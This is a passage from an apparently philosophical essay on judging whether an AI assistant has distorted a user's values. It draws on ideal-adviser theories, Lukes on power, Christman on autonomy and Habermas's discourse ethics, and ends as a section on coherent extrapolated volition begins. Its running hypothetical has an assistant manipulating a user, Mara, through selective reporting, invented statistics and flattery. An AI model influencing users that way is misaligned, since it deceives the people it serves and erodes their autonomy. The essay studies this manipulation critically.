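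One might choose the ideal self most similar to the actual person. Horne doubts that similarity would identify a single self, and he sees no reason why it should give a self authority, since we idealize because the actual person is often wrong. He then considers letting the ideal selves vote. A suitable voting rule might break most of the ties and favour moderate options, but the result would be so hard to work out, and so remote from Greenie's own concerns, that it might not motivate her.

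Horne's own solution is modelled on trusteeship. If Greenie could survey all her possible ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that self would want her to do. Giving her this choice may seem odd, since her flaws were the reason for idealizing. He replies that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she can't choose one that isn't, and that leaving the final choice to her keeps the answer connected to who she is.

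This is an appealing way for someone to decide how to live, but a poor test of influence. An assistant could get Mara to care less about strangers by making the novelist seem more attractive than the aid worker, without corrupting any of her ideal selves. The influenced Mara would then choose the novelist as her trustee and approve of her own 0.4. To stop the influence from securing its own approval, we would have to ask which trustee the earlier Mara would have chosen.

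A vote suits the diagnosis better, because the result doesn't have to motivate Mara and there are only two possible verdicts. But we would need to know how to count the voters. Suppose three ideal Maras favour weights of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3, so two of them think the assistant moved her the wrong way. If the one at 0.3 is a novelist, there may be an equally ideal playwright and poet who would also settle near 0.3, and adding them would reverse the majority. The idea of full information doesn't determine whether these three count as one adviser or three.

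Two equally qualified advisers could therefore disagree about whether the assistant distorted what Mara wants, even if they agreed about what it said, which of her beliefs were false and why her weight fell. An adviser who favors a weight of 0.6 would call the fall a distortion, while one who favors 0.3 would call it an improvement. In such a case it seems best to give no verdict, as we might decline to say whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Otherwise the assistant's developers could cite one fully informed Mara, the novelist, and its critics could cite another, the aid worker.

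If every adviser placed her above 0.45, it wouldn't matter which one we consulted, and their agreement would be good but not conclusive evidence against the assistant. All the advisers start from the same Mara and could inherit the same distortion. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they have an objective interest in things the rest of us find repulsive. Agreement between advisers who began as very different people would be more reassuring, but Railton, unlike Smith, doesn't expect it. Mara's advisers would all know that a charity had spent years playing on her guilt, but Railton's account doesn't require any of them to give the guilt less weight for that reason.

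## Connolly, Lukes and the test of how a want arose

Political theorists who study power have a stronger reason than Railton to ask where a want came from, because rulers can control people by giving them wants that suit the rulers. In *Power*, first published in 1974 and later expanded, Lukes (2005) says that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Lukes considers shaping what B wants the most effective use of power, because B may then never object.

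Earlier political scientists had looked for power in disagreements. Robert Dahl studied public decisions in New Haven in the 1950s and recorded whose preferences prevailed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that powerful people can also keep a grievance from reaching a decision, but they thought an observer who could find no grievance, even a hidden one, had to treat the consensus as genuine. Lukes called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional. His third dimension covers cases in which power keeps grievances from forming, perhaps because people can't imagine an alternative or believe that God ordained their place in society.

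This kind of power is hard to prove. When two sides openly disagree, we know what the loser would have done if he had won, because he was trying to do it. But if B contentedly does what suits A, we have to work out what B would otherwise have wanted and, Lukes adds, how A changed it. Mara's case is like this, since she has no quarrel with her assistant.

Lukes doesn't require A to intend the effect. In his view, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers don't know about the danger, as long as they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same standard, the developers of Mara's assistant couldn't excuse themselves by saying they never meant to make her less generous, if a study of their users would have revealed the effect.

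### Trying both policies

Lukes relates people's real interests to what they would want if they were able to choose. He quotes the American political theorist William Connolly, who defined policy x as more in a person's interest than policy y if the person, after experiencing the results of both, would choose x as "the result he would rather have for himself". Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, argued that no definition of interests is morally neutral, because each draws attention to wants formed under some conditions and away from wants formed under others. Political scientists who debated which definition was easiest to measure were therefore also deciding whose wants would count.

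Mara could nearly carry out Connolly's test by living for a year at 0.5 and another at 0.4, then choosing. This is far less than Mara-Plus has to do, though the first year would still affect how she experienced the second. The phrase "for himself" is a bigger problem because Mara's giving mostly affects other people. Connolly was defining a person's interests, and an assistant could distort Mara's concern for strangers without harming her interests.

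If A has already shaped B's wants, B might try both policies and still choose the one that suits A. Lukes therefore adds that B must choose under "conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. This condition is partly a safeguard against tyranny, since a ruler who could decide what his subjects really wanted could justify almost anything as for their own good.

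The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes two ways to define a person's real interests. One is by what she would want with perfect knowledge, and the other is by what she would discover under good conditions, such as freedom from coercion and deprivation. Lukes uses good conditions, which have the advantage of sometimes existing, so we can observe what people choose under them.

### Two steel towns

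Lukes found his best example in Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up, even though the company rarely took a public position. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head". Gary also had a strong party organization, whose leaders had little to gain from clean air because it benefits everyone a little and does no particular group a favour.

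East Chicago shows what Gary might have done without a single dominant company. It is a comparison case like the Mara who never used the assistant, except that we can observe it. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. The correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and Lukes concedes that they only weakly support Crenson's hypotheses.

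The comparison is persuasive because hardly anyone wants to be poisoned, but Lukes also has to assume that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, the steelworkers may have stayed silent because they had made a hard choice that they understood. Crenson may also have shown only that people in Gary gave up asking for clean air, not that they stopped wanting it. Lukes himself places the study on the borderline between his second and third dimensions.

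A similar study of AI assistants could compare people like Mara who used one with similar people who didn't. It might show that the assistant lowers the weight people give to strangers by 0.1 on average. But we would have no assumption as safe as the one about poison for deciding which group's weight was undistorted.

### When control is relaxed

Most cases offer no second city for comparison, so Lukes also looks at what people do when those in power lose some control. He takes the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who noticed that a subordinate group may profess one view of the world and occasionally act on another. Gramsci pointed to the enormous losses the Church suffered when the French Revolution disrupted its contact with believers. Lukes adds the Czechs' reaction when the state relaxed its control in 1968.

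Lukes's fullest example is caste in India. To an outsider, the lower castes could seem to accept a hierarchy that put them at the bottom, but at various times Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism. Lukes takes this as evidence that power had produced their apparent acceptance of low status. He also notes that lower castes often adopted Brahmin customs to raise their standing, though he admits that this could be a way of accepting the hierarchy.

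Such evidence suggests that control affected how people behaved, but it doesn't show that it changed what they wanted. The political scientist James Scott, whose work Lukes discusses at length, argued that slaves and peasants mostly pretend to accept their position. If so, a mass conversion reveals a want people had all along. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that people may also talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes are sour. After a rent increase left her unable to give, Mara might have decided that aid rarely works, and the assistant might only have agreed with her.

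Lukes replies that pretence and real acceptance can coexist in the same people, and that power can encourage resignation without anyone planning it. Both replies are plausible, but an observer must still find out which explanation fits the case.

For Mara, relaxing control would mean giving up the assistant for a few months. If she drifted back to 0.5, we might conclude that the assistant had been holding her at 0.4. But good influences wear off too, so a patient's relapse after leaving therapy doesn't show that the therapy distorted her wants.

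### Who decides what the real interests are

Two early critics, Alan Bradshaw and Ted Benton, objected that Lukes's observer ends up supplying the "real interests" he claims to find. Benton argued that the observer has to judge how someone would feel under conditions that may never have existed, and so assigns interests to that person from outside, however good his intentions. The observer must also decide when A has withdrawn enough power, and whether a third party has taken A's place. Ambedkar's converts, for example, left one religious authority for another. Benton also doubted that someone with a radically different upbringing would still be the same person, and Bradshaw thought that removing one source of power after another would leave that person in a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". McCoy finds that the familiar complaint that people are voting against their interests similarly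 assumes outsiders can know what those interests are.

In the 2005 edition, Lukes partly concedes the point. He no longer thinks there is a single set of real interests that could settle every dispute. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and how, and the researcher has to justify both. A materialist who wants to explain why workers accept capitalism will look at their material interests. A follower of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum will look at whether people have the basic capabilities a fully human life requires.

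This answer may satisfy a social scientist, but it makes influence harder to judge. An economist who equated Mara's interests with her savings would clear the assistant, while a moralist who equated them with her ideals might condemn it. Both could give respectable reasons for defining her interests as they did.

Lukes keeps a role for the outside standpoint, and he seems right to. If power can shape people's beliefs and desires, their own reports can't always settle the matter. He cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that the economist Amartya Sen had used. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. One could see that something was wrong with the widows' answers without deciding what they should want. But this works because health, unlike Mara's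 concern for strangers, is something a doctor can check.

### Giving the verdict back to the person

Another way to answer Bradshaw and Benton is to let the person judge. The origin test is whether she would give up a want or belief if she learned how she came to hold it. Geuss developed a version in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), where he explains how the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas could call an ideology false without relying on ordinary scientific evidence. Geuss says that Habermas means false in the sense of "reflective unacceptability", in a passage quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing. A belief is reflectively unacceptable if people hold it only because they acquired it under coercive conditions, and would drop it if they realized this.

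The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a similar "critical theory test" in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) for cases where disadvantaged people accept a story that justifies their disadvantage. The test is whether they would still believe the story if they properly understood how they came to believe it. Suppose peasants believe that God chose their king, then learn that they believe this only because the king pays the priests who taught them. If they would then stop believing it, their present belief does nothing to justify his rule.

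No observer has to say what the peasants should believe instead. Likewise, we could judge the assistant's influence on Mara without knowing whether her reflective endpoint is 0.6 or 0.3. We can also use the origin test to detect unfair means, which we would miss if we only compared distances from her endpoint. If flattery had moved Mara to her endpoint, she could still reject the flattery once she learned about it.

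A critic of Habermas in The New York Review of Books found it unclear how the way we acquired a belief could make it false. The critic has a point, since a liar can teach someone a truth by accident. But the origin test doesn't have to show that a belief is false. If Mara learned that the assistant had invented its figures about aid, she would lose her reason for thinking that aid rarely works, and she could then look at the evidence. She can't check her concern for strangers in the same way, so its history matters more. The test is also riskier for wants, because if she drops a good one for a bad reason, she has no other way to catch the mistake.

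### Whether she would have resisted

*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) develops a related test for when a desire is a person's own. Christman accepts that no one is self-made and that every desire has outside causes. He also observes that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what people prefer without stopping them from doing it, so we can't detect the problem by looking for obstacles.

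Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

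Christman asks for much less than Brandt. Mara's beliefs would only have to be free of obvious contradictions, and her preferences consistent enough that if she preferred A to B and B to C, she also preferred A to C. She wouldn't need to know all the available facts about aid. Christman avoids a more objective standard because it would separate autonomy from the decisions that real people make. Mele noticed that Christman's rationality condition covered only reflection on how the desire developed, so someone could acquire a desire properly and still be irrational about it now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

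The versions give different results when someone likes a want but dislikes its history. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, gives the example of loving to play the piano but hating the techniques of a crotchety old teacher. The pianist would have resisted the lessons, so by Christman's condition her desire to play may not be autonomous. But remembering the lessons wouldn't make her give up the piano, so she passes the test that Geuss and Williams propose. Both results seem right if the tests answer different questions, since she has a complaint against her teacher but no reason to stop playing.

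An embarrassing origin is not enough reason to suspect a want. Suppose Mara began listening to jazz to impress a man and now loves it. She would probably laugh at the story and keep listening. If she had seen what she was doing at the time, she might have resisted, but only out of pride. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who remarks that we generally come to like the foods we were fed as children, and that it would be absurd to call this domination by our culture.

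### People trained to approve of their training

The origin test is harder to apply to a person whose training has also shaped her opinion of the training. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lukes quotes, John Stuart Mill wrote that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they turned the whole force of education to that purpose. A Victorian woman might learn exactly how her upbringing had made her submissive and still approve of it, because it had taught her that women need such an upbringing. Her approval would be a product of the influence we were using the test to judge.

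Christman saw this problem in Robert Young's account. Young held that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning what produced it. Christman replied that severe enough conditioning could also control how she reacts to learning this. Requiring the desire to fit with the rest of her life does not help either, because someone could coherently manipulate her whole life, not just one desire.

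His own test has a condition about factors that inhibit self-reflection, which may rule out the Victorian woman's approval. But someone has to decide which factors do this. An upbringing that teaches a girl never to question her husband seems a clear case. A religious education that teaches people to distrust their doubts is less clear, as is a scientific one that teaches them to dismiss astrology without considering it. The test therefore still needs an observer, but he judges only whether the woman is able to think about her wants, not what they should be. That is an improvement on telling her what her interests are, and he can look for evidence of her ability to reflect. Mill noted that growing numbers of women were aware of their position, which suggests that their upbringing had not made reflection impossible.

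Christman also defends the person's right to give a surprising answer. He thinks someone could autonomously want a process to form her choices, however manipulative that process seems. If Mara had asked the assistant to nag her until she stopped giving out of guilt, the assistant would have been carrying out her decision. We would still need to know that she had made that decision before the nagging began.

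### Changes that a person can steer

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has applied a standard of this kind to AI. She judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, regardless of whether the new values are good. In her example, Daniel, who once fell asleep at a jazz concert, suspects that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening closely and comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love it, but after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological coercion and drugs on its members. Ammann argues that the two cases differ in how far each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

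She uses a third character, Finley, to show that some cases are mixed. A recommender system fills Finley's feed with videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley did not set out to explore jazz, and the system's makers built it mainly to earn money, perhaps by encouraging compulsive viewing. But Finley could have stopped watching much more easily than Elsa could have left the cult. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid an action with a good result, such as pressing a button that would instantly make everyone peaceful.

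This standard avoids having to guess how a person would react to her own history. Designers can ask whether users can change course, and give them more ways to do so. But the ability to stop does little for someone who doesn't notice anything happening. Mara could have closed the assistant on any evening during the six months, but she had no reason to, because each conversation seemed helpful. Ammann regards self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account of legitimacy.

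### Mara reads the log

Suppose Mara reads a full record of the conversations and notices for the first time that whenever she mentioned donating, the assistant described an aid programme that had failed and praised her for looking after herself. It seldom mentioned a programme that had worked. If she is angry, stops believing that aid rarely works and no longer endorses her weight of 0.4, she has rejected both the influence and its result. If she says that she would have told the assistant to stop but is glad to have more time for her novel, she is in the pianist's position, and she may keep the want even though the assistant treated her badly.

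Some of what Mara finds may be hard to classify. If the assistant gave her an accurate report on a failed programme, we could say that either the assistant or the report changed her mind. Lukes is similarly torn over whether rational persuasion is a form of power, since A causes B to think differently but B freely accepts A's reasons. Each report Mara read could also be sound while the selection was misleading. She would have trouble seeing this from the log alone, because it doesn't record what the assistant left out. She would need a comparison like Crenson's, perhaps with the answers another assistant gave to people who asked similar questions.

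She would also have to work out which of several hundred conversations had moved her, if any of them did. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that an account based on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Her reaction could also depend on incidental things. Six months of mild remarks may look like a campaign when she reads them in one sitting, and she may be more suspicious if a journalist hands her the log than if the developers do.

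If Mara approves of everything she reads, we learn less than if she objects. The assistant may have treated her fairly, or she may have learned to trust it so completely that nothing in the log could disturb her. We could ask how she would have reacted to the log before the six months began, but the earlier Mara might also have resisted a good therapist whose point she couldn't yet see. If Mara objects after the six months, that is better evidence, because she rejects the assistant's influence even while under it.

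Even then, she could reject 0.4 without knowing what weight to adopt instead. She could return to 0.5, but the charity that spent years playing on her guilt may have led her to that weight. It would have to pass the same test, but nobody kept a log of what the charity did.

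## Habermas's ideal speech situation

When Mara reads a log alone, she can check her judgment only with that same judgment, which the charity and the assistant may both have shaped. Other people could notice things that she can't. An aid worker could name the successful programmes that the assistant never mentioned, and a friend could ask why she feels guilty only after opening the charity's letters. Geuss developed the origin test while explaining Habermas's view of ideology. Habermas himself made this kind of exchange the benchmark, comparing what people now accept with what they would agree on in a free and equal discussion.

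Habermas could not treat agreement alone as the test, because he had seen a whole society go wrong together. He was 15 when Nazi Germany fell. The Los Angeles Times obituary, *Juergen Habermas, influential German philosopher, dies at 96* (2026), quotes his memory of suddenly seeing that it was "a politically criminal system in which you had lived". He therefore needed to describe the conditions under which agreement would matter.

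### From one reflector to many

Immanuel Kant told each person to act only on principles that she could will as a law for everyone, a test she can carry out by herself. Habermas asks her to put the principle to everyone it affects, as Finlayson and Rees explain in their encyclopedia entry *Jürgen Habermas*. A norm, meaning a rule about how people ought to act, is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion and accept its foreseeable consequences for everyone's interests.

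This gives strangers a say they lack in Brandt's and Railton's accounts. Mara-Plus may know vividly what it is like to live a day's walk from the nearest clinic, but she consults only her own wants when she advises Mara. In a discussion, a mother who lives that far from a clinic could speak for herself and reject a rule that left her out.

The discussion also covers what people take their own needs to be. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas says that an agreement is free of deception only if participants can question how others interpret their own needs. If Mara said she needed more time for herself, someone could ask whether she was tired of helping people or tired of the charity's phone calls, and she might realize that it was the phone calls.

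### The conditions

In papers from the early 1970s, Habermas described an "ideal speech situation" in which everyone has an equal chance to start a discussion and keep it going. *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, a set of lecture slides, lists an equal chance to offer interpretations and justifications among his demands on rational discussion. Everyone must also have an equal chance to challenge those that others offer. The remaining conditions concern the participants' relationships outside the discussion. Participants must be equally able to express their feelings and wishes, to give or refuse orders, and to hold each other to account. An employee does not have an equal chance to speak if he may say anything in a meeting but his boss can fire him afterwards.

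*Legitimation Crisis* adds that "no force except that of the better argument" may operate, and that the participants must have no motive except to find the truth together. These conditions are so demanding that an agreement doesn't qualify if Mara gives up a point because she likes the person she is talking to.

In the 1980s, Habermas restated the conditions as rules of discourse, which he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Finlayson and Rees list them in nearly these words:

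1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may be prevented, by internal or external coercion, from exercising these rights.

Other rules require participants to be consistent, to assert only what they believe, and to justify an assertion on request or give a reason for declining.

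The later rules look easier to satisfy because they mostly grant permissions. A shy person in a room of confident talkers may be allowed to speak without having an equal chance of being heard. The third rule protects her if shyness counts as internal coercion, but Habermas's list leaves that open.

### Finding an interest that nobody mentions

In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas uses the ideal to look for interests that a society suppresses. He asks how its members would have interpreted their needs, and which norms they would have accepted, if they had decided through free discussion and with adequate knowledge of the constraints on their society. He holds the society's level of economic development fixed. The theorist then compares these imagined norms with the existing ones. Where they differ, the existing norms may be suppressing what Habermas calls a generalizable interest, one that everybody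 affected could share.

Habermas's own example is the bargain between labour and capital. He thinks a compromise is justified only if the parties have roughly equal power and their interests really can't be shared. When either condition fails, he calls the result a pseudo-compromise. Even a bargain between equals is doubtful if it keeps people from discussing whether their interests conflict.

Suppose that a steel company and its union negotiate wages every year but leave the speed of the production line to the managers. The workers don't complain, because everyone they know regards the speed as the managers' business. We then imagine a discussion among workers, managers, shareholders and the workers' families. They all know the injury rates, the company's costs and the price of imported steel, and no one can lose a job over what they say.

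They begin with wages, and find that another dollar for the workers is a dollar less for the shareholders. This conflict remains after they discuss it, so bargaining is a reasonable way to handle it. They then discuss the speed of the line. Suppose a slower line would prevent most of the injuries, and the savings from fewer stoppages would cover the lost output. Everyone could accept the slower line. The actual bargain excludes the question, so the difference between that bargain and the arrangement everyone could accept is evidence that the bargain suppresses a shared interest in safety.

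If a slower line would bankrupt the company instead, workers who knew this might choose to keep the current speed, and their silence would then conceal nothing. The verdict therefore depends on facts about steelmaking and on a guess about what people would say. Habermas acknowledges the guess, writing that a discussion a theorist simulates for others "can lead only to a hypothetical result". The people themselves would have to hold the discussion to confirm it directly.

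Habermas does allow for indirect evidence from conflicts. If the theorist is right about the line, we should expect workers to fight over its speed when they can, for example in a strike the union didn't approve. This assumes that the interests people reveal in a fight are close to those they would express in a free discussion. That is doubtful, since strikers who want safety may demand money because it is easier to win.

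He also reviews other signs of suppressed interests that the sociologist Claus Offe collected, such as formal rules that exclude some demands, or differences between political systems. Comparing systems does not reveal what all of them exclude. If every steel town left the speed of the production line to managers, a study like Crenson's would show nothing unusual about any of them.

### What speakers take for granted

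Habermas's early papers led readers to see the ideal speech situation as a state that a society could approach. He also described it as an assumption people make whenever they argue, and he relied on this description in his later work. When Mara tries to convince a friend that aid works, she assumes that he could be moved by a good argument. If she learned that he had agreed only because he owed her money, she would no longer think she had convinced him. She can treat their conversation as an argument even if she believes it involves some pressure, but not if she regards that pressure as irrelevant.

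In a German-language conversation with Demmerling and Krüger, Habermas discusses the assumptions he called the "ideal speech situation". These assumptions often go beyond reality or contradict it. He says he regrets the name because he finds it misleading to make a set of assumptions sound like a thing.

To identify the assumptions, Habermas looked for statements that undermine themselves when someone asserts them. Finlayson and Rees give the example "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves could be true, but a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it. Habermas thought that denying a rule of discourse while arguing would produce a similar conflict. By his account, this test identifies the rules but does not justify them.

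He also warned against using the ideal as a blueprint. He criticized John Rawls for supposing that a philosopher could design the norms of a good society "on the drafting table" and then check the real one against them. Habermas thought this was a task for citizens. This makes him more modest about the comparison with the steel company, and he did not develop the model of suppressed interests in his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Critics such as Herbert Schnädelbach and Charles Taylor replied that describing how people reason can't by itself justify criticizing their society.

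Under the revised standard, we can still object when someone silences Mara or dodges her questions, and we don't need to know where a perfect discussion would end to do so. But without a projected result, we have no endpoint from which to measure the 0.4 and the 0.5.

### Actual people or ideal ones

In *Of Gods and demons*, Lukes (1982) poses a dilemma for Habermas's claim that people can resolve moral and political disagreements rationally. If the participants in the discussion are actual people, they bring their distortions with them, and peasants who believe that God chose their king will say so. If they are ideal people, the theorist has already decided how they think, and so has assumed that they will agree.

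Habermas can answer that the participants are actual people and only the conditions are ideal. The participants can discuss their distortions, because anyone may question how others interpret their own needs. This works for some distortions. For example, if the charity exaggerated what Mara's money would do, an aid worker can correct her. It works less well for the Victorian woman whose upbringing taught her to approve of her own submission. She might use her equal right to speak to say that her husband should speak for her. One could call her upbringing internal coercion and insist that she overcome it first, but the theorist would then be choosing an ideal participant.

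A similar problem arises because no real discussion could include everyone affected by a norm, some of whom are not yet born. Habermas therefore lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their points of view. Finlayson and Rees point out that a discussion might then consist of two people imagining everyone else. They conclude that the difference between this and one person reflecting alone has "all but disappeared". That seems too strong, because a second person can still notice when Mara has given an imaginary villager the opinions that suit her, and Mara is unlikely to notice this herself.

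The philosopher Christopher McMahon raised the further difficulty that joint judgment can mean two things. It may mean only that everyone independently reaches the same conclusion, in which case each of them could have reached it alone. Or it may mean that each person must suspend judgment until the others have decided, which McMahon finds incoherent because nobody would have a reason to go first. Habermas seems to need something in between, in which people form tentative opinions and revise them as they hear objections. Ordinary discussions work this way, but the revisions may not end in agreement.

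### Whether speakers have accepted the rules

Geuss denies that speaking commits people to Habermas's rules at all. In *The last nineteenth century German philosopher* (Geuss 2019), he agrees that speakers make assumptions. If he orders wine in French in Lille, he assumes that the waiter understands French. But Habermas needs assumptions that nobody could change and that give everyone duties, and Geuss sees no argument for these. If Geuss denies presupposing that he and Habermas would agree after talking long enough under ideal conditions, Habermas could insist that he presupposes it unknowingly, but Geuss thinks this merely repeats the claim.

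He is equally unconvinced by the argument from self-undermining statements. Saying "I am not now speaking English" seems self-refuting, but a spy could arrange to use the sentence as a code for being in danger, and then it could be true. The argument only works if the rules of language are fixed in advance, which is the point in dispute.

Seyla Benhabib defends Habermas by saying that he analyses the presuppositions speakers actually make. Geuss replies that these might then be like the rules of chess. If a player stops following the rules halfway through a game, his opponent can say that it isn't chess any more, but the player may have more pressing concerns. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that Habermas came to regard his account of these presuppositions as a fallible hypothesis. But he still claimed that they hold for all speakers,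 which Geuss denies. Amy Allen similarly argues that Habermas depends on a theory of modernization that treats European modernity as the most developed stage of history.

These are serious objections to a theory of morality, but a test of influence doesn't require the rules of argument to be universal. Someone who openly abandons a chess game wrongs nobody, but someone who moves the pieces as he likes while letting his opponent think they are still playing is cheating, whether or not the rules of chess are universal. If Mara asks the assistant whether aid works and it answers with what look like reasons, its developers have invited her to treat the exchange as an honest argument. They can't then defend a misleading selection by saying that the assistant was never bound by the rules of argument. Geuss's objection has more force against applying the standard to a perfume advertisement, which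 doesn't pretend to argue.

### A discussion with nothing left to discuss

Albrecht Wellmer, another philosopher in the Frankfurt tradition, questioned whether an ideal consensus makes sense as the goal of discussion. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), he argued that people have to communicate because they know different things and understand each other imperfectly. An ideal consensus, he said, would remove these differences and misunderstandings, and with them any need to talk.

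Habermas came to accept that a final agreement that made all further talk superfluous is not a meaningful goal, and his later position doesn't need one. When Mara argues with her friend, she has to assume that neither of them is suppressing a relevant objection today, but she doesn't have to imagine a final conversation that would end all debate. The drawback is that any agreement remains provisional. If a well-informed group settles on 0.5 this year and a cheap new vaccine leads them to 0.6 next year, the benchmark changes to 0.6 too.

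Wellmer also argued that people should accept a claim because of the reasons that led to agreement, not because of the agreement itself. This is clearest for beliefs about the world, since everyone might agree based on the best available evidence and still be wrong. Habermas eventually gave up defining truth as what people would agree on in ideal conditions, though he kept a version of this view for moral norms.

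### Fair discussions with different results

Even a coherent ideal might not produce a single result. According to the New York Review of Books, Geuss doubts that "pre-dynastic Egyptians, ninth-century French serfs" and modern readers would all agree on what counts as coercion. People with more in common could also diverge. Suppose one group hears first from the mother who lives far from a clinic, and comes to think of giving as rescue. Another hears first from exhausted volunteers, and comes to think of it as a burden to share fairly. The rules determine who may speak, but not in what order or for how long, so both groups could follow every rule and still recommend different weights, 0.6 and 0.35.

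Habermas could ask the two groups to meet and continue talking. If they still disagreed, he could say that their interests can't all be shared and that they should compromise. But disagreement after a month of talking might also mean that they needed another month, and they can't tell from the rules which it is.

He reduced the problem in the 1990s by separating moral questions from what he called ethical ones. Moral questions concern justice, and everyone affected must be able to accept the answer. Ethical questions concern what a good life is for a person or a community, so he did not expect universal agreement about them. On this view, what well-off people owe to strangers is a moral question, while whether Mara should spend a free evening on her novel is an ethical one, as long as she does what she owes. If everyone could agree on a minimum weight of 0.3, then 0.4 and 0.5 would both be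 permissible, and the discussion would not show that either was distorted. If the minimum were 0.45, the assistant would have moved her from meeting her obligations to falling short of them.

Benhabib, Hilary Putnam and others doubt that the two kinds of question can be separated so neatly. To set the minimum, the participants would need to decide how much Mara may keep for her own projects, and this depends partly on whether they regard a novel as a serious purpose or a pastime. Their ideas about a good life would affect their conclusion about justice.

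Someone can also agree to a norm without wanting to follow it. Habermas (1998) acknowledges that there is "no direct route" from agreement in discussion to action, and gives weakness of will as an example. Mara might sincerely agree that she owes strangers a weight of 0.45 and keep living by 0.4. The difference could come from the assistant's influence or from the difficulty of doing what one thinks is right.

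### Mara and a partner who is not an equal

Mara's conversations with the assistant satisfy some of the rules. She can raise any subject, question anything it tells her and describe her needs as frankly as she likes. She may speak more freely than she would with a friend, because she doesn't fear its disapproval.

However, the people her decision affects, those who depend on a clinic, take no part in the conversation, and the assistant can speak for them only if it chooses to or Mara asks. The sincerity rule is also hard to apply, because it is unclear whether the assistant believes what it asserts. It can justify an answer whenever Mara asks, but the justification may have little to do with what produced the answer. She also can't hold it to account as she could a friend, who would have to face her if his advice turned out badly.

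Habermas faced a similar inequality early in his career, when he took psychoanalysis as a model for freeing people from self-deception. Critics objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an analyst and a patient are not equals. Habermas himself had written that "in Enlightenment there are only participants", so nobody may enlighten others from a superior position. In some ways, Mara and the assistant are less equal than a patient and an analyst. The assistant remembers everything she has told it, while she knows almost nothing about why it answers as it does, and its developers can change its behaviour without joining the conversation.

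These faults mean that her agreement with the assistant counts for little on its own. They don't prove that her weight of 0.4 is distorted. Reading a book could meet equally few of the conditions, since its author can't hear her objections, yet she could still learn from it. The assistant's praise for looking after herself clearly influenced her by something other than argument. Its selective reports were at least arguments, and a participant with the missing evidence could have answered them.

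Mara can therefore take the assistant's arguments to people who can answer them. (An AI system might help in another role, like the mediator that researchers named after Habermas.) Suppose she asks a nurse from one of the clinics, a sceptical economist and a friend who has watched her wear herself out. The nurse and the economist soon agree that "aid rarely works" is false of the programmes she was funding. The argument that people who give too much tend to burn out and stop holds up better, and the nurse says she has seen it happen. Mara might then keep her 0.4 for a reason the others accept, although she first heard it from an assistant that was flattering her. If only the praise is left once she sets the false claim aside, she has no argument to bring them.

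## Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and Christiano's simulated reflection

Mara's friends can tell her which of the assistant's arguments hold up, but not what she would think after another fifty years of such conversations. Two AI safety researchers have proposed that a machine could work this out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people could think under much better conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described an imaginary setting in which a simulated person reflects for as long as necessary, and defined an AI's goal by the result.

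Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to give an AI a goal without having to list human values, not to judge influence. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this approach as specifying values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. A list would preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed it with their own ideals.

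### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition". If a friend knew the diamond was in box B but gave him box A, Fred would get what he asked for and then wish he had asked for the other box.

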